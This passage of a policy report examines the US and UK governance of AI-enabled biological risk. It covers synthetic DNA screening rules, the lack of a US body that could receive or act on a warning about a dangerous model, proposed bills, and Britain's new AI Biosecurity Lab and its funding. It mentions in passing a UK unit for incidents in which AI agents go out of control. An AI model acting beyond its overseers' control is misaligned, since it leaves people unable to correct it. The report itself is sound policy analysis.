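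Companies began screening orders for synthetic DNA long before the recent concern about AI. In 2002 scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, which showed that the technology could be misused. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how private groups developed screening software in the mid-2000s for suppliers to use voluntarily. Members of an industry group later committed to a shared protocol that closely resembles the government's voluntary guidance.

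Suppliers may not have to buy screening software, since AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) lists three free tools: the Common Mechanism, SecureDNA and SeqScreen Nano. A company still has to pay staff to investigate matches and check customers, and it may lose impatient buyers to a competitor that asks fewer questions. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, chief executive of the DNA manufacturer Ansa Biotechnologies, objects to relying on companies' goodwill.

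### The 2024 framework

The Biden administration tried to use research funding to make screening more common. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* on 29 April 2024, in response to the president's executive order on AI. Scientists with federal funding for life sciences research would have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that followed the framework. The same condition applied to benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the user's own laboratory.

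According to guidance from Rutgers University, from 26 April 2025 suppliers had to state publicly that they followed the framework, screen orders and customers, report suspicious orders, keep records for at least three years and protect their information from theft. Suppliers could choose their own screening software but were supposed to apply any available standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department.

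Nine days after those duties began, President Trump signed an order on the safety of biological research. The order required agencies to revise or replace the framework, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, part of the US health department. Suppliers then had to prepare for further changes in the old framework without knowing what would replace it.

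One of those changes was due on 13 October 2026, when the minimum length for screening would fall from 200 nucleotides to 50. (Nucleotides are the building blocks of DNA and RNA.) Checking shorter stretches lets software detect smaller pieces of a dangerous sequence, but it can also cause more false alarms, because dangerous organisms share many short stretches with harmless relatives.

Suppliers were also supposed to start screening for sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they do not resemble anything on a government list. Less than two weeks before the deadline, Ram (2026) reported in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had not issued its promised guidance on how to do this. Such screening makes sense as AI tools become better at designing unfamiliar proteins, but it requires predicting what an unfamiliar sequence will do, which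 is the problem Feldman and colleagues raised. Without guidance, two careful suppliers could reach different conclusions about the same order.

### What the November 2026 policy requires

The White House issued the replacement, the 2026 National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6), on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline in Trump's order. Phie Jacobs reported on the policy for *Science* in *To Deter Bioterrorism, U.S. Imposes New Rules on Ordering Synthetic DNA*, and 王 (2026) summarised that report in Chinese in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. The government will phase in the rules over 340 days, so they take full effect in October 2027.

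NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that the policy, like the 2024 framework, applies to people and organisations that receive federal money for life sciences research, whether directly or through another organisation. They may buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers only from certified companies, which the policy calls "Adherent Suppliers". The main changes are in what those companies must do and who checks them.

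| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum length for screening | 200 nucleotides, due to fall to 50 in October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| Evidence that a supplier complies | The supplier's own public statement | Certification, with screening software that NIST has verified |
| Records | At least three years | At least eight years |
| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Screeners report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers report concerns they cannot resolve |
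| Benchtop synthesisers | Controls on their sale | The machine must also refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised |

NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them, and test screeners and suppliers for weaknesses. A shared list and algorithm should reduce the inconsistency that the 2024 framework allowed by letting suppliers choose their own software. However, a mistake in the shared list could affect every certified supplier.

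The reporting rules could supply some of the signals that RAND wants agencies to combine. If several suppliers each have a minor concern about the same customer, the FBI may be able to see all of those concerns. But the policy covers the sale of DNA and synthesisers, so information from AI companies would need a separate arrangement.

Screening was voluntary for most of its history, but the 2024 framework made it a condition of federal funding, so 王's article is not quite right to describe it as voluntary until the new policy. The bigger change under the new policy is that suppliers can no longer simply declare that they comply. Drew Endy, the Stanford synthetic biologist, considered the move to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt also welcomed the policy and expected it to make misuse harder, though he thought some of its key terms were vague.

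### How the government will enforce it

The penalties fall mainly on scientists and their institutions, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Because the policy ties payments to compliance, a laboratory that took federal money while breaking the rules could face action under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. It could also lose its funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

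This gives a university a strong reason to control purchasing centrally, because one careless order could threaten grants across many departments. Esvelt also expects the policy to place a large extra burden on the staff who oversee biosafety at research institutions. If approval becomes slow, legitimate scientists will lose time.

A supplier has a financial reason to qualify, because without certification it can't sell to federally funded researchers. A company that sells mostly to universities could lose much of its business, but one with only private customers would lose nothing.

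NIST's part of the enforcement may be the least secure. Its duties are "subject to the availability of funding", and Endy pointed out that it has to do a great deal in a short time without knowing whether it will get the money. The policy relies on NIST to verify the screeners that suppliers use, so if this work falls behind, the government may have to delay the rules or accept suppliers that nobody has tested properly.

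### What the policy leaves out

Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals don't have to follow the policy. Under the policy, agencies should encourage screening of all orders, but it includes no way to enforce this. Suppliers with both public and private customers may screen everyone, since running two systems could be awkward. Esvelt hopes they will, because this would make it harder for a skilled individual acting alone to obtain dangerous DNA.

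The gap matters because RAND expects controls on materials to work best against individuals with few resources, who may well have no federal grant. The rules would cover a graduate student or university employee, but they would help against someone outside the research system only if suppliers chose to apply the same checks to everyone.

Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University raised another problem. The rules for benchtop synthesisers apply only to new machines, and many laboratories already have older ones. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy the old machines back, but does not require them to. She also noted that synthetic DNA is only one possible source of risk, and wants more money for vaccines, hospitals and other preparations for pandemics, whatever their cause.

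A future administration could also rewrite the policy, as this one did with the 2024 framework. The policy calls for a review at least every four years, which is sensible in a field that changes quickly, but suppliers may hesitate to invest in expensive systems if the rules could change again after an election.

The funder Sentinel Bio has suggested three goals for 2030 in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026). More than 80% of companies that provide synthetic DNA or benchtop machines would screen both orders and customers, 90% of providers would identify sequences of concern in realistic tests, and legitimate customers could still get genetic material cheaply and easily. Measuring all three is a good idea, because a supplier could catch more dangerous orders simply by refusing anything unfamiliar. One weakness is that the 80% target counts companies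 rather than orders, so the figure could be much the same whether the companies that did not screen were tiny or among the largest in the market.

### The bills in Congress

Congress could extend screening to private customers. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, S. 3741, in January 2026. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* explains that the bill would have the Commerce Secretary require suppliers to screen orders and customers. This would put a legal duty on the suppliers themselves, whoever was paying for the research. The bill would also create a programme at NIST for testing biosecurity tools and require a review of the government's existing powers and a plan to fill the gaps.

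The House has its own bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197. NTI wants lawmakers to combine the two bills and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Under NTI's proposal, the rules would cover every supplier, reseller and manufacturer of benchtop machines. Commerce would have a year to issue them and would review them every two years, twice as often as the current policy requires. NIST would test whether screeners could recognise AI-designed sequences.

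A law has unusually broad support. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that in an open letter in June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined scientists in asking Congress to require screening and record-keeping. The AI companies would not bear most of the cost of rules on DNA suppliers, and such rules might reduce the pressure to restrict their own models. But leaders of American DNA manufacturers also signed, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), and their support is more persuasive because their companies would have to do the screening and record-keeping.

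Responsible manufacturers also have a commercial reason to want a law, since it would stop competitors from saving money by skipping checks. AEI reports that many in the industry favour mandatory screening, but its evidence comes from interviews with companies and from scientists who had publicly supported legislation, so it may not represent the firms that would struggle most to comply.

Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to serve its own interests. For example, large suppliers might favour requirements that small rivals could not afford. AEI argues that uniform standards would help prevent this. Free software supports AEI's case, but much depends on the price of certification and the staff time each flagged order takes.

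### Suppliers in other countries

Federally funded laboratories must buy from certified companies, so the policy gives foreign suppliers that want their business a reason to meet US standards. Hopkins expects such requirements to spread screening abroad through commercial pressure, without the need for a treaty. She recommends aligning the American rules with international ISO standards, which would make it easier for suppliers to meet several countries' requirements at once.

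This pressure is weak on suppliers with few American customers and absent for those with none. Orders between foreign customers and suppliers depend on the laws where they operate. The campaign group ARI (2026) reported in January that the European Commission had included screening in a biotechnology bill and that the British government would consider making it mandatory. Hopkins says New Zealand is also working on the problem. RAND's team warns that several of its nine measures become less effective if the United States acts alone. Screening has this weakness because a supplier anywhere can ship DNA across a border.

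## Who is responsible in the United States

Suppose that, two weeks before a company plans to release a new model, outside testers report that it lets people with little training solve biology laboratory problems that used to need an expert's judgement. Someone would have to check the result, decide whether the release can go ahead, and help hospitals prepare in case the model contributes to an attack.

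An AI company that found a biological risk while testing a model before release could keep the finding to itself. Congress has not given any agency broad authority over AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a briefing for lawmakers. Federal biosecurity rules mostly concern laboratories. The Federal Select Agent Program carries legal penalties but covers only certain dangerous organisms and toxins, and a July 2026 policy on high-risk research does not apply to most purely computational work. Some states require AI companies to report critical incidents, but a result from testing before release may not count.

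### Who would receive the warning

A company that wanted to notify the government would probably go to CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. Its full name is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, reflecting President Trump's order that federal agencies replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

CAISI was in poor shape when a reporter examined it in November, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. That budget would pay for about five trials a year like the 2025 laboratory trial with novices, if the centre did nothing else.

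The centre also had no permanent director. In April the government hired a director and fired them within days. The replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has since run both.

In August, members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. Without those reports, outsiders can't tell whether CAISI found no problems in a model, found a problem that the company then fixed, or never tested the model.

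Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear officials could change or bury findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, wants nonpartisan or bipartisan technical experts to do this work. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

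A direct line to the White House could get a quick decision on a dangerous model, which a small Commerce Department office might struggle to get. But if staff report informally, there may be no record of what they concluded before political officials saw the results. CAISSI could partly answer the critics by publishing its results again, leaving out dangerous details.

Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asks what government testing is for when officials also encourage companies to hire their own evaluators. In this example, government testing would clearly be useful, because the company has a financial reason to doubt the outside testers' result and CAISI does not.

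### Who would judge it

CAISI could repeat the tests, but it couldn't rule that the model was too dangerous to release. The Belfer Center points out that CAISI's assessments are voluntary and that its parent institute, NIST, can issue only voluntary standards for AI safety. The company would make the decision using its own threshold. Executive Order 14409 gives the director of the NSA a similar decision, but only for cyber capabilities.

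Agreeing on a threshold in advance can prevent both panic and delay. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) describes learning in 2023 that H5N1 influenza had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. The national security adviser asked whether to brief the president at once. If the cases were the start of a pandemic, the government would have had to commit billions of dollars to vaccines and treatments within days. Panjabi's team had already agreed to look for sustained spread between people. They compared data from nearby emergency rooms with data from earlier years, found no unexpected rise, and decided not to alert the president.

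Panjabi proposes three similar triggers for AI and biology:

- Someone without advanced expertise uses AI to overcome experimental problems that used to require expert judgement.
- Someone orders an AI-generated sequence of concern from a DNA supplier, or runs one through an automated laboratory.
- AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience that dangerous biological work requires.

The testers' warning would come close to meeting the first of these triggers. Panjabi pairs the triggers with independent testing before release, tools for tracing AI-generated sequences, and wider screening by DNA suppliers and automated laboratories. All three are sensible, but they mostly help people notice a trigger or make misuse harder in advance. In the Cambodian case, everyone knew what the response would be if the virus was spreading between people. Panjabi's list for AI still needs to specify the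 response to a trigger, such as who could delay a release and for how long.

### Who could order a response

If the company decided to go ahead, officials would have few suitable powers. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* says the United States lacks, among other things, mandatory review before release and the authority to stop a deployment.

The Commerce Department could impose export controls on a model, as it did on Fable 5, but those controls restrict access by foreigners. A company that could check its users' nationality might keep serving Americans, including any who wanted to make a weapon.

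Persuasion may be enough in many cases. OpenAI corrected the weakness that SecureBio found in GPT-6.2 Astra without a government order. Persuasion is least likely to work on a company that cares little about the risk or would be badly hurt by a delay.

### Who would prepare hospitals

The health department leads the response to pandemics, the Defense Department deals with biological weapons, and the Agriculture Department protects crops and livestock. *Biodefense Blind Spot* (Nabi, 2026) points out that the 2022 National Biodefense Strategy spread its goals across fifteen agencies, none of which is responsible for coordinating the work.

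Some division of responsibility is reasonable, because a cattle disease and an attack on soldiers require different specialists. But a warning about an AI model doesn't clearly belong to any of these departments, because nobody would know yet whether misuse would lead to a human disease, a crop disease or nothing at all. Someone at the Commerce Department would have to think of telling the health department, which would then have to decide what to tell hospitals.

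Hospitals could respond to the warning by checking their stocks of respirators, their isolation rooms and how quickly they could send an unusual sample for sequencing. They could not order a particular vaccine, since the warning would not identify a pathogen. Officials might have to ask hospitals to make these checks without explaining why, because the details could help an attacker.

Nabi thinks the government treats natural pandemics and deliberate attacks too much alike. For example, a system that looks for new variants in patients' samples won't notice suspicious purchases of DNA or equipment. He is right that finding an attacker requires different information. But hospitals need much the same staff and equipment whatever caused the outbreak, so preparing for the two completely separately would duplicate a lot of work.

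The White House used to have a central office for coordinating biosecurity. A workshop report from CGSR (2026), a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, lists that function among several national biosecurity institutions that the government has stood down.

### How cybersecurity compares

Several agencies share responsibility for cybersecurity too, but more of the jobs are clearly assigned. CISA can give binding instructions to civilian government agencies. Congress also created a National Cyber Director in the White House to advise the president and coordinate the agencies' work.

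| Task | Dangerous cyber ability | Dangerous biological ability |
|---|---|---|
| Receive the warning | The agencies that run the voluntary review under Executive Order 14409 | Probably CAISSI, if the company chooses to share it |
| Judge the danger | The director of the NSA | The company, using its own threshold |
| Order a response | No dedicated power; Commerce has used export controls | No dedicated power; Commerce could try export controls |
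| Help defenders prepare | CISA, with a Treasury clearinghouse for software flaws | The health, defence and agriculture departments, each for its own area |
| Coordinate from the White House | The National Cyber Director | No permanent office since the stand-down |

Roles are clearer in cybersecurity than in biology, but although CISA, the NSA and the National Cyber Director all existed in June, they did not prevent the confusion over Fable 5. The biggest gap in both fields is that the government has no power designed to stop a dangerous release. Biology has additional gaps before and after the decision whether to stop one.

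### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor models during training and use, in areas that include biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical threats.
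- An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the internal team and the auditor.

Under the accord, the testers' warning would probably reach the internal team, the auditor and the board committee, but none of the four layers includes telling the government. Panjabi mainly objects that companies still largely decide what the safeguards should look like and when a risk is serious enough to act on.

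An outside auditor might still catch a failure like the missing classifiers on Anthropic's contractor platforms. But this kind of audit would not help if the controls worked as the company intended and the company had set its threshold too high.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could lead to a shared biological threshold. Crowell & Moring warns that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns, because plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating the pace of development. According to the accord, turning the commitments into law may make sense "over time".

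By the end of November, the accord had produced little that outsiders could check. The Associated Press reported in early November that the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies, and nobody appears to have published an audit or a shared standard since.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days after the signing, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it, and its three vice-chairs come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Defense Department and the government's personnel office. Its remit includes biosecurity, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, but none of its four leaders runs a health agency.

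The group has 120 days to report to Trump on the risks of AI, standards for advanced models, civil liberties and the possible harm from too much regulation. If the 120 days began with the announcement on 4 October, the report is due on 1 February 2027. The group does not appear to have published any findings yet.

Under its reported charter, the group will examine whether AI companies should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to get around safeguards. A duty limited to those events would not cover the testers' warning, because nobody has broken into anything or misused the model. The group would have to add dangerous test results to the list.

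Critics doubt that a task force can do the job. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, said it lacked a lasting strategy with authority from Congress. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that the choice of leaders treats model safety as a national security matter for officials to settle in secret. Some secrecy is unavoidable in biology, but officials could still announce which models they have reviewed and what they decided.

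### Proposals to assign the work

The Federation of American Scientists wants to strengthen Executive Order 14409. Under the order, the director of the NSA both sets the standard for dangerous cyber ability and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The federation proposes that research centres that work mainly for the government, such as MITRE and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, should assess the standards. NIST would publish the criteria for choosing the trusted partners that get early access to a model. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

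These centres don't depend on money from AI developers, which gives them an advantage over many private evaluators. They are less independent of the government, because the Defense Department would designate them and already pays for much of their work, and the NSA is part of that department. The federation accepts that another assessor would take time and money, but considers this manageable because the centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff.

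Neither change would extend the order to biology. A president could do that by adding a biological benchmark and naming officials to receive the testers' warning and judge the results. This would not require a new law, though companies could still refuse to take part.

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) focuses on what the government would need to judge a model well: standard tests, repeatable uplift trials, and secure facilities for the most sensitive work. It also recommends a two-way exchange like the one in cybersecurity, in which the government would tell developers about biological threats and agencies would get access to advanced commercial models. These preparations are useful, but the commission does not choose an agency to run them.

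The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, recommends in *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) lead the testing of advanced biological design tools, with help from an existing task force of several agencies and from AI safety institutes abroad. Companies and universities often release these tools without any government test.

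A CSIS working group on health security recommends, among other measures, a White House Office of Biopreparedness within the National Security Council, with authority to coordinate agencies' biodefence budgets (CSIS, *Protecting Americans from Biological Threats*, reprinted by The Republic of Agora, 2026). That authority matters because departments can easily ignore a coordinator who has no influence over their money. Together, the two CSIS proposals would provide a tester and a coordinator, but not the power to make a company wait.

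### The Belfer Center's regulator

The Belfer Center's August report makes the most far-reaching proposal. It recommends that Congress authorise a federal body to write binding rules on safety testing, define which models the rules cover, set risk thresholds, test models itself and fine companies that break the rules. Congress could give these powers to CAISSI instead of creating a new agency. Anthropic supported part of this idea in June, when it proposed that developers of the most advanced models test them, publish the findings and answer to a government agency.

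The Belfer Center also makes proposals for the other steps in the example. AI developers would have to report any dangerous capability demonstrated in testing. A "fusion cell" inside CAISSI would house AI specialists with staff from the health, defence and energy departments and the intelligence agencies. A dedicated biosecurity team at the health department would coordinate with the rest of the government. Hospitals with more than 100 beds would keep a permanent clinical trials office so that doctors could start testing treatments quickly in an emergency.

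Of these plans, only this one covers the whole path from the testers' finding to a hospital, but it depends on Congress to pass and fund several laws. The powers listed for the new body do not expressly include blocking a release, and a fine might not deter a company that expected to earn much more from the model.

The Belfer Center's paper on dual-use biotechnology proposes instead that the government license private auditors to enforce safety requirements. Officials would define the results they wanted, and NIST or CAISI would supply technical standards. Private firms could probably hire specialists faster than the government can. But if developers chose and paid their own auditors, lenient firms would attract more business, so the government would have to check the auditors closely and revoke licences when necessary.

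### Whether CAISSI is the right choice

Many of these plans give CAISI a central role because it already tests models and knows the companies. In testimony to a House committee, Pannu (2025) asked Congress to let CAISI define the small group of biological models that pose a risk to society. A narrow definition would spare most academic tools from new rules. NTI (2025) asked for reliable annual funding for the centre and, separately, asked Congress to choose or create a lead agency for biosecurity oversight.

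The centre that the Associated Press described in November would struggle to do any of this. Legal powers would not help it much without a permanent director, more staff and permission to publish. A larger budget would also need some protection, because officials who can quietly cut it can influence the centre's findings.

Nabi would divide the work between existing agencies instead. DARPA, the military research agency, would lead the testing of powerful biological design tools, and an office at the Department of Homeland Security would enforce DNA screening. But Nabi also wants CAISSI to test the same kind of tools before release. Unless someone separated these duties, DARPA and CAISSI would have much the same job, even though the plan is meant to reduce overlap.

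### Bills that would assign the duty

Members of Congress have proposed several homes for parts of this work, and none of the proposals below has become law.

| Proposal | Who would be responsible | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department | Test the most powerful models before release, with compulsory participation |
| S. 501 | Health department | Write a national strategy for threats to public health from AI |
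| S. 3952 | NIST | Develop standards and tools for evaluating AI |
| S. 3741 | Commerce Department | Require DNA suppliers to screen orders and customers |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft | CAISSI and CISA, among others | Help the people who maintain open-source software find and fix flaws |

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would do the most to address the testers' warning. It would require developers to submit their most powerful models for testing before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The Energy Department is a plausible tester because its national laboratories already do secret work on weapons and have powerful computers. However, the bill selects models by how much computing power they use, so it might miss specialised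 biological tools, which can be dangerous while using far less.

The health department would have been responsible under an older approach. Bill text collected by AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, would have the department's Assistant Secretary for Preparedness and Response assess whether people could use AI, including open-source models, to develop new pathogens or biological weapons. The Assistant Secretary's staff know far more about hospitals than CAISSI's staff do, but they would still need someone else's access to the models.

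The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a House draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Trahan circulated in June 2026, shows how specific a duty can be. CISA would give grants to developers of important open-source software, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and AI companies would have to give those developers access to models that can find and repair flaws. A biological equivalent would name the office that pays vaccine developers and public health laboratories, and would require AI companies to give them access to their models. The draft would also override state AI laws for three years (Nextgov, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). Depending on the final wording, that could remove some of companies' current reporting duties.

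Bills that do not pass before the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again. The Super Intelligence Force's report is due about a month later, so its recommendations could influence the new versions.

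## The United Kingdom's AI Biosecurity Lab

The British government has gone further than the American government by giving AI biosecurity its own organisation. On 24 October 2026 it announced the AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use frontier models to strengthen the country's defences against biological threats. The lab is part of a new National AI Biosecurity Initiative that also involves the government's existing health, animal and defence laboratories.

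The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) calls the lab the world's first dedicated AI biosecurity organisation. Groups such as SecureBio came earlier, but the lab may well be the first that a government has founded. It will be an independent non-profit with enough autonomy to move as fast as an AI company.

### What the lab will do

The lab will start by working on earlier detection of new threats and faster development of vaccines, treatments and other medical countermeasures.

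Britain already collects much of the data that detection requires. According to the UK government's July progress report, *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) can collect and analyse wastewater from 31 sites. The government planned to extend metagenomic testing for severe respiratory illness to as many as 30 hospital trusts, and had reached 18 sites by July. These tests gave a diagnosis in seven hours on average, compared with two to three days for standard tests.

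A related programme pools data from hospital samples in a national database. Last winter it found microbes suspected of causing disease in over 90% of about 900 samples. Most were presumably familiar germs, so this doesn't show that the system would recognise an engineered one. AI might help pick out unfamiliar microbes from so much genetic data, and the July report had already called for more use of frontier models in this work.

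The UK government credits a University of Cambridge team with the first vaccine designed entirely by AI, which should protect against a whole family of viruses, provisionally the coronaviruses. But trials and manufacturing usually take much longer than design, so the lab will need partners outside the AI industry. It will work with the medicines regulator to prepare for health emergencies and to inform the rules for AI-designed medicines. Moderna's vaccine centre in Oxfordshire, which opened in 2025, could manufacture some of what the lab helps to design. The Cabinet Office has not said whether the lab will run experiments itself or leave them to its partners.

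### Public money and company credits

The government will provide £100 million. OpenAI has promised another £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models through Rosalind Biodefense. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, model access and technical support. Google DeepMind will join research projects and may offer access to its models, and Basecamp Research, a London company, will share its biological AI models and expertise.

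*UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) points out that the companies are contributing model credits, not cash. The lab can spend each company's credits only with that company, which sets the prices, and unused credits cost the company almost nothing. Adding the credits to the public money to get "up to £300 million", as the government does, therefore makes the lab look better funded than it is.

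The credits could still pay for a lot of work. At Project Glasswing's price of $125 per million output tokens, £100 million in credits (about $134 million) would buy roughly a trillion output tokens, or hundreds of billions of words. AI agents can use up tokens quickly, but the lab is more likely to run short of scientists and experiments than of model access. It will have to pay for scientists and experiments from the £100 million in cash and any philanthropic donations, which the government hopes to attract.

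The gift is small relative to Anthropic's spending. CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* puts the company's operating expenses last year at more than $12 billion, so even the full £100 million would be about 1% of that.

The government tried a similar approach in cybersecurity in 2024. The Cabinet Office's *UK and its allies must stay one step ahead* announced a Laboratory for AI Security Research with £8.22 million of public money and invited companies to add more. The biosecurity lab will get about twelve times as much from the government and has commitments from companies from the start.

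### The rest of the package

The Chancellor, John Healey, announced the lab before his Budget as part of a larger set of measures. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists five main security items.

| Programme | New public money | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million | Use AI to detect biological threats and develop countermeasures |
| Rest of the National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £65 million | Strengthen disease surveillance and develop countermeasures for priority pathogens |
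| AI Security Institute (AISI) | £120 million | Test AI models and develop technical standards |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Use AI agents to defend against cyberattacks |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | Use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy |

Biology gets £165 million, compared with £130 million for the two cyber programmes. The Budget on 28 October confirmed the biosecurity and AISI funding. It also included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents in which AI agents go out of control, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

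The new biosecurity money is small compared with the £1.83 billion the government had already announced for a network of national biosecurity centres, including £580 million for Porton Down, the site of its defence laboratory. The centres will matter to the AI Biosecurity Lab because its software can improve detection only if somebody collects and tests samples.

DSIT, the government's science and technology department, had planned to give AISI £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, or £240 million in total. The extra £120 million raises that total by half. If the government spreads it over the same four years, AISI will get an average of £90 million a year. Its American counterpart at the Commerce Department gets $10 million.

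### Who tests, who defends and who plans

Britain now has separate organisations for measuring the danger from AI models and for building defences against biological threats. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* explains that AISI tests the most powerful models before release. The new lab will use such models to help health agencies and drug developers. Keeping these jobs separate is sensible because an organisation that depended on a company's credits would find it harder to publish unfavourable test results about that company.

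The two also differ in legal status. AISI is a directorate of DSIT, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, so a minister has to answer for it in Parliament. A non-profit can accept donations and may be able to hire specialists faster, but it is less clear who would answer for its mistakes. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab with OpenAI, Anthropic*, sees the lab as part of a wider British strategy of creating AI institutions outside existing departments.

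The 2023 Biological Security Strategy guides the UK's overall planning and aims to make the country resilient to biological threats by 2030. It covers natural outbreaks, accidents and deliberate attacks, and divides the work into understanding, preventing, detecting and responding to threats. The strategy made a minister responsible for carrying it out, according to HS Today's *UK to Launch ‘Biothreats Radar’ While Addressing the Risks of Biotechnology*.

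Each of the strategy's 15 goals has one or more lead departments. DSIT leads on responsible innovation, which includes AI and biology, while UKHSA leads on disease surveillance and diagnostic tests. The Cabinet Office leads on coordination, data sharing and emergency exercises. The work is spread across government, much as it is in the United States, but Britain has a permanent department in charge of coordinating it.

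DSIT is also responsible for deciding on new rules. In the July report, Keir Starmer's government promised to decide whether guidance on DNA screening should become law, and to look at options for legislation on "dual-use risks from AI-enabled biological capabilities". That government has since left office. Even if the new ministers keep these promises, looking at options is an early step. The October package does not give AISI or the lab the power to delay a model's release.

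### Where a warning would go

If a dangerous biological ability were found in a model two weeks before its release, AISI could tell DSIT at once, because it is part of that department. It is less clear how AISI's finding would reach UKHSA, the hospitals or the new lab.

The July report describes AISI's contribution to biological security mainly as a published review of trends in AI capabilities. The first review came out in December 2025, and the government expects a second to inform its policy on AI and biology. An annual review can help officials decide on rules, but would be of little use for a model two weeks from release.

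Senior officials from several departments also meet every quarter to discuss the strategy. If AISI made its discovery on a random day, the chance of a meeting in the next two weeks would be only about 15% (14 days out of 91). Officials could phone each other instead of waiting, and ministers get frequent briefings on biological threats. Some arrangements are also secret for national security reasons. But the government has not published a procedure that sets out who must hear about a dangerous test result, or how soon.

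Information about an outbreak has a much clearer route. The Biothreats Radar, a system that the Cabinet Office oversees, combines government data with public reports about human, animal and plant diseases. Fourteen departments and agencies use it, and it helped them respond to a hantavirus outbreak this year. If the new lab's tools detected an unusual virus in wastewater, UKHSA could add the finding to the radar. The radar tracks pathogens, however, so it has no obvious place for a warning about an AI model.

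Information would also need to flow back to AISI. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) leads a group of laboratories that is learning to tell whether someone has engineered an organism. If the group found signs of engineering in an outbreak, AISI could test whether any available model would have helped with the work. AISI's results could also help the AI Biosecurity Lab choose its priorities by showing which kinds of dangerous work models are getting better at. Because the lab is outside government and works closely with AI companies, AISI would need clear rules about which findings it could share with the lab.

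Cybersecurity had a test of this kind two days before the lab was announced. AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and 32 British government services went offline temporarily while engineers dealt with the flaws. LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI* reports that the National Cyber Security Centre worked with OpenAI, whose technology had helped find the flaws, to limit the damage. The centre was an obvious organisation for OpenAI to work with, but a company that discovered a biological danger might have to choose between AISI, UKHSA, Dstl and the Cabinet Office.

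### Depending on the companies that create the risk

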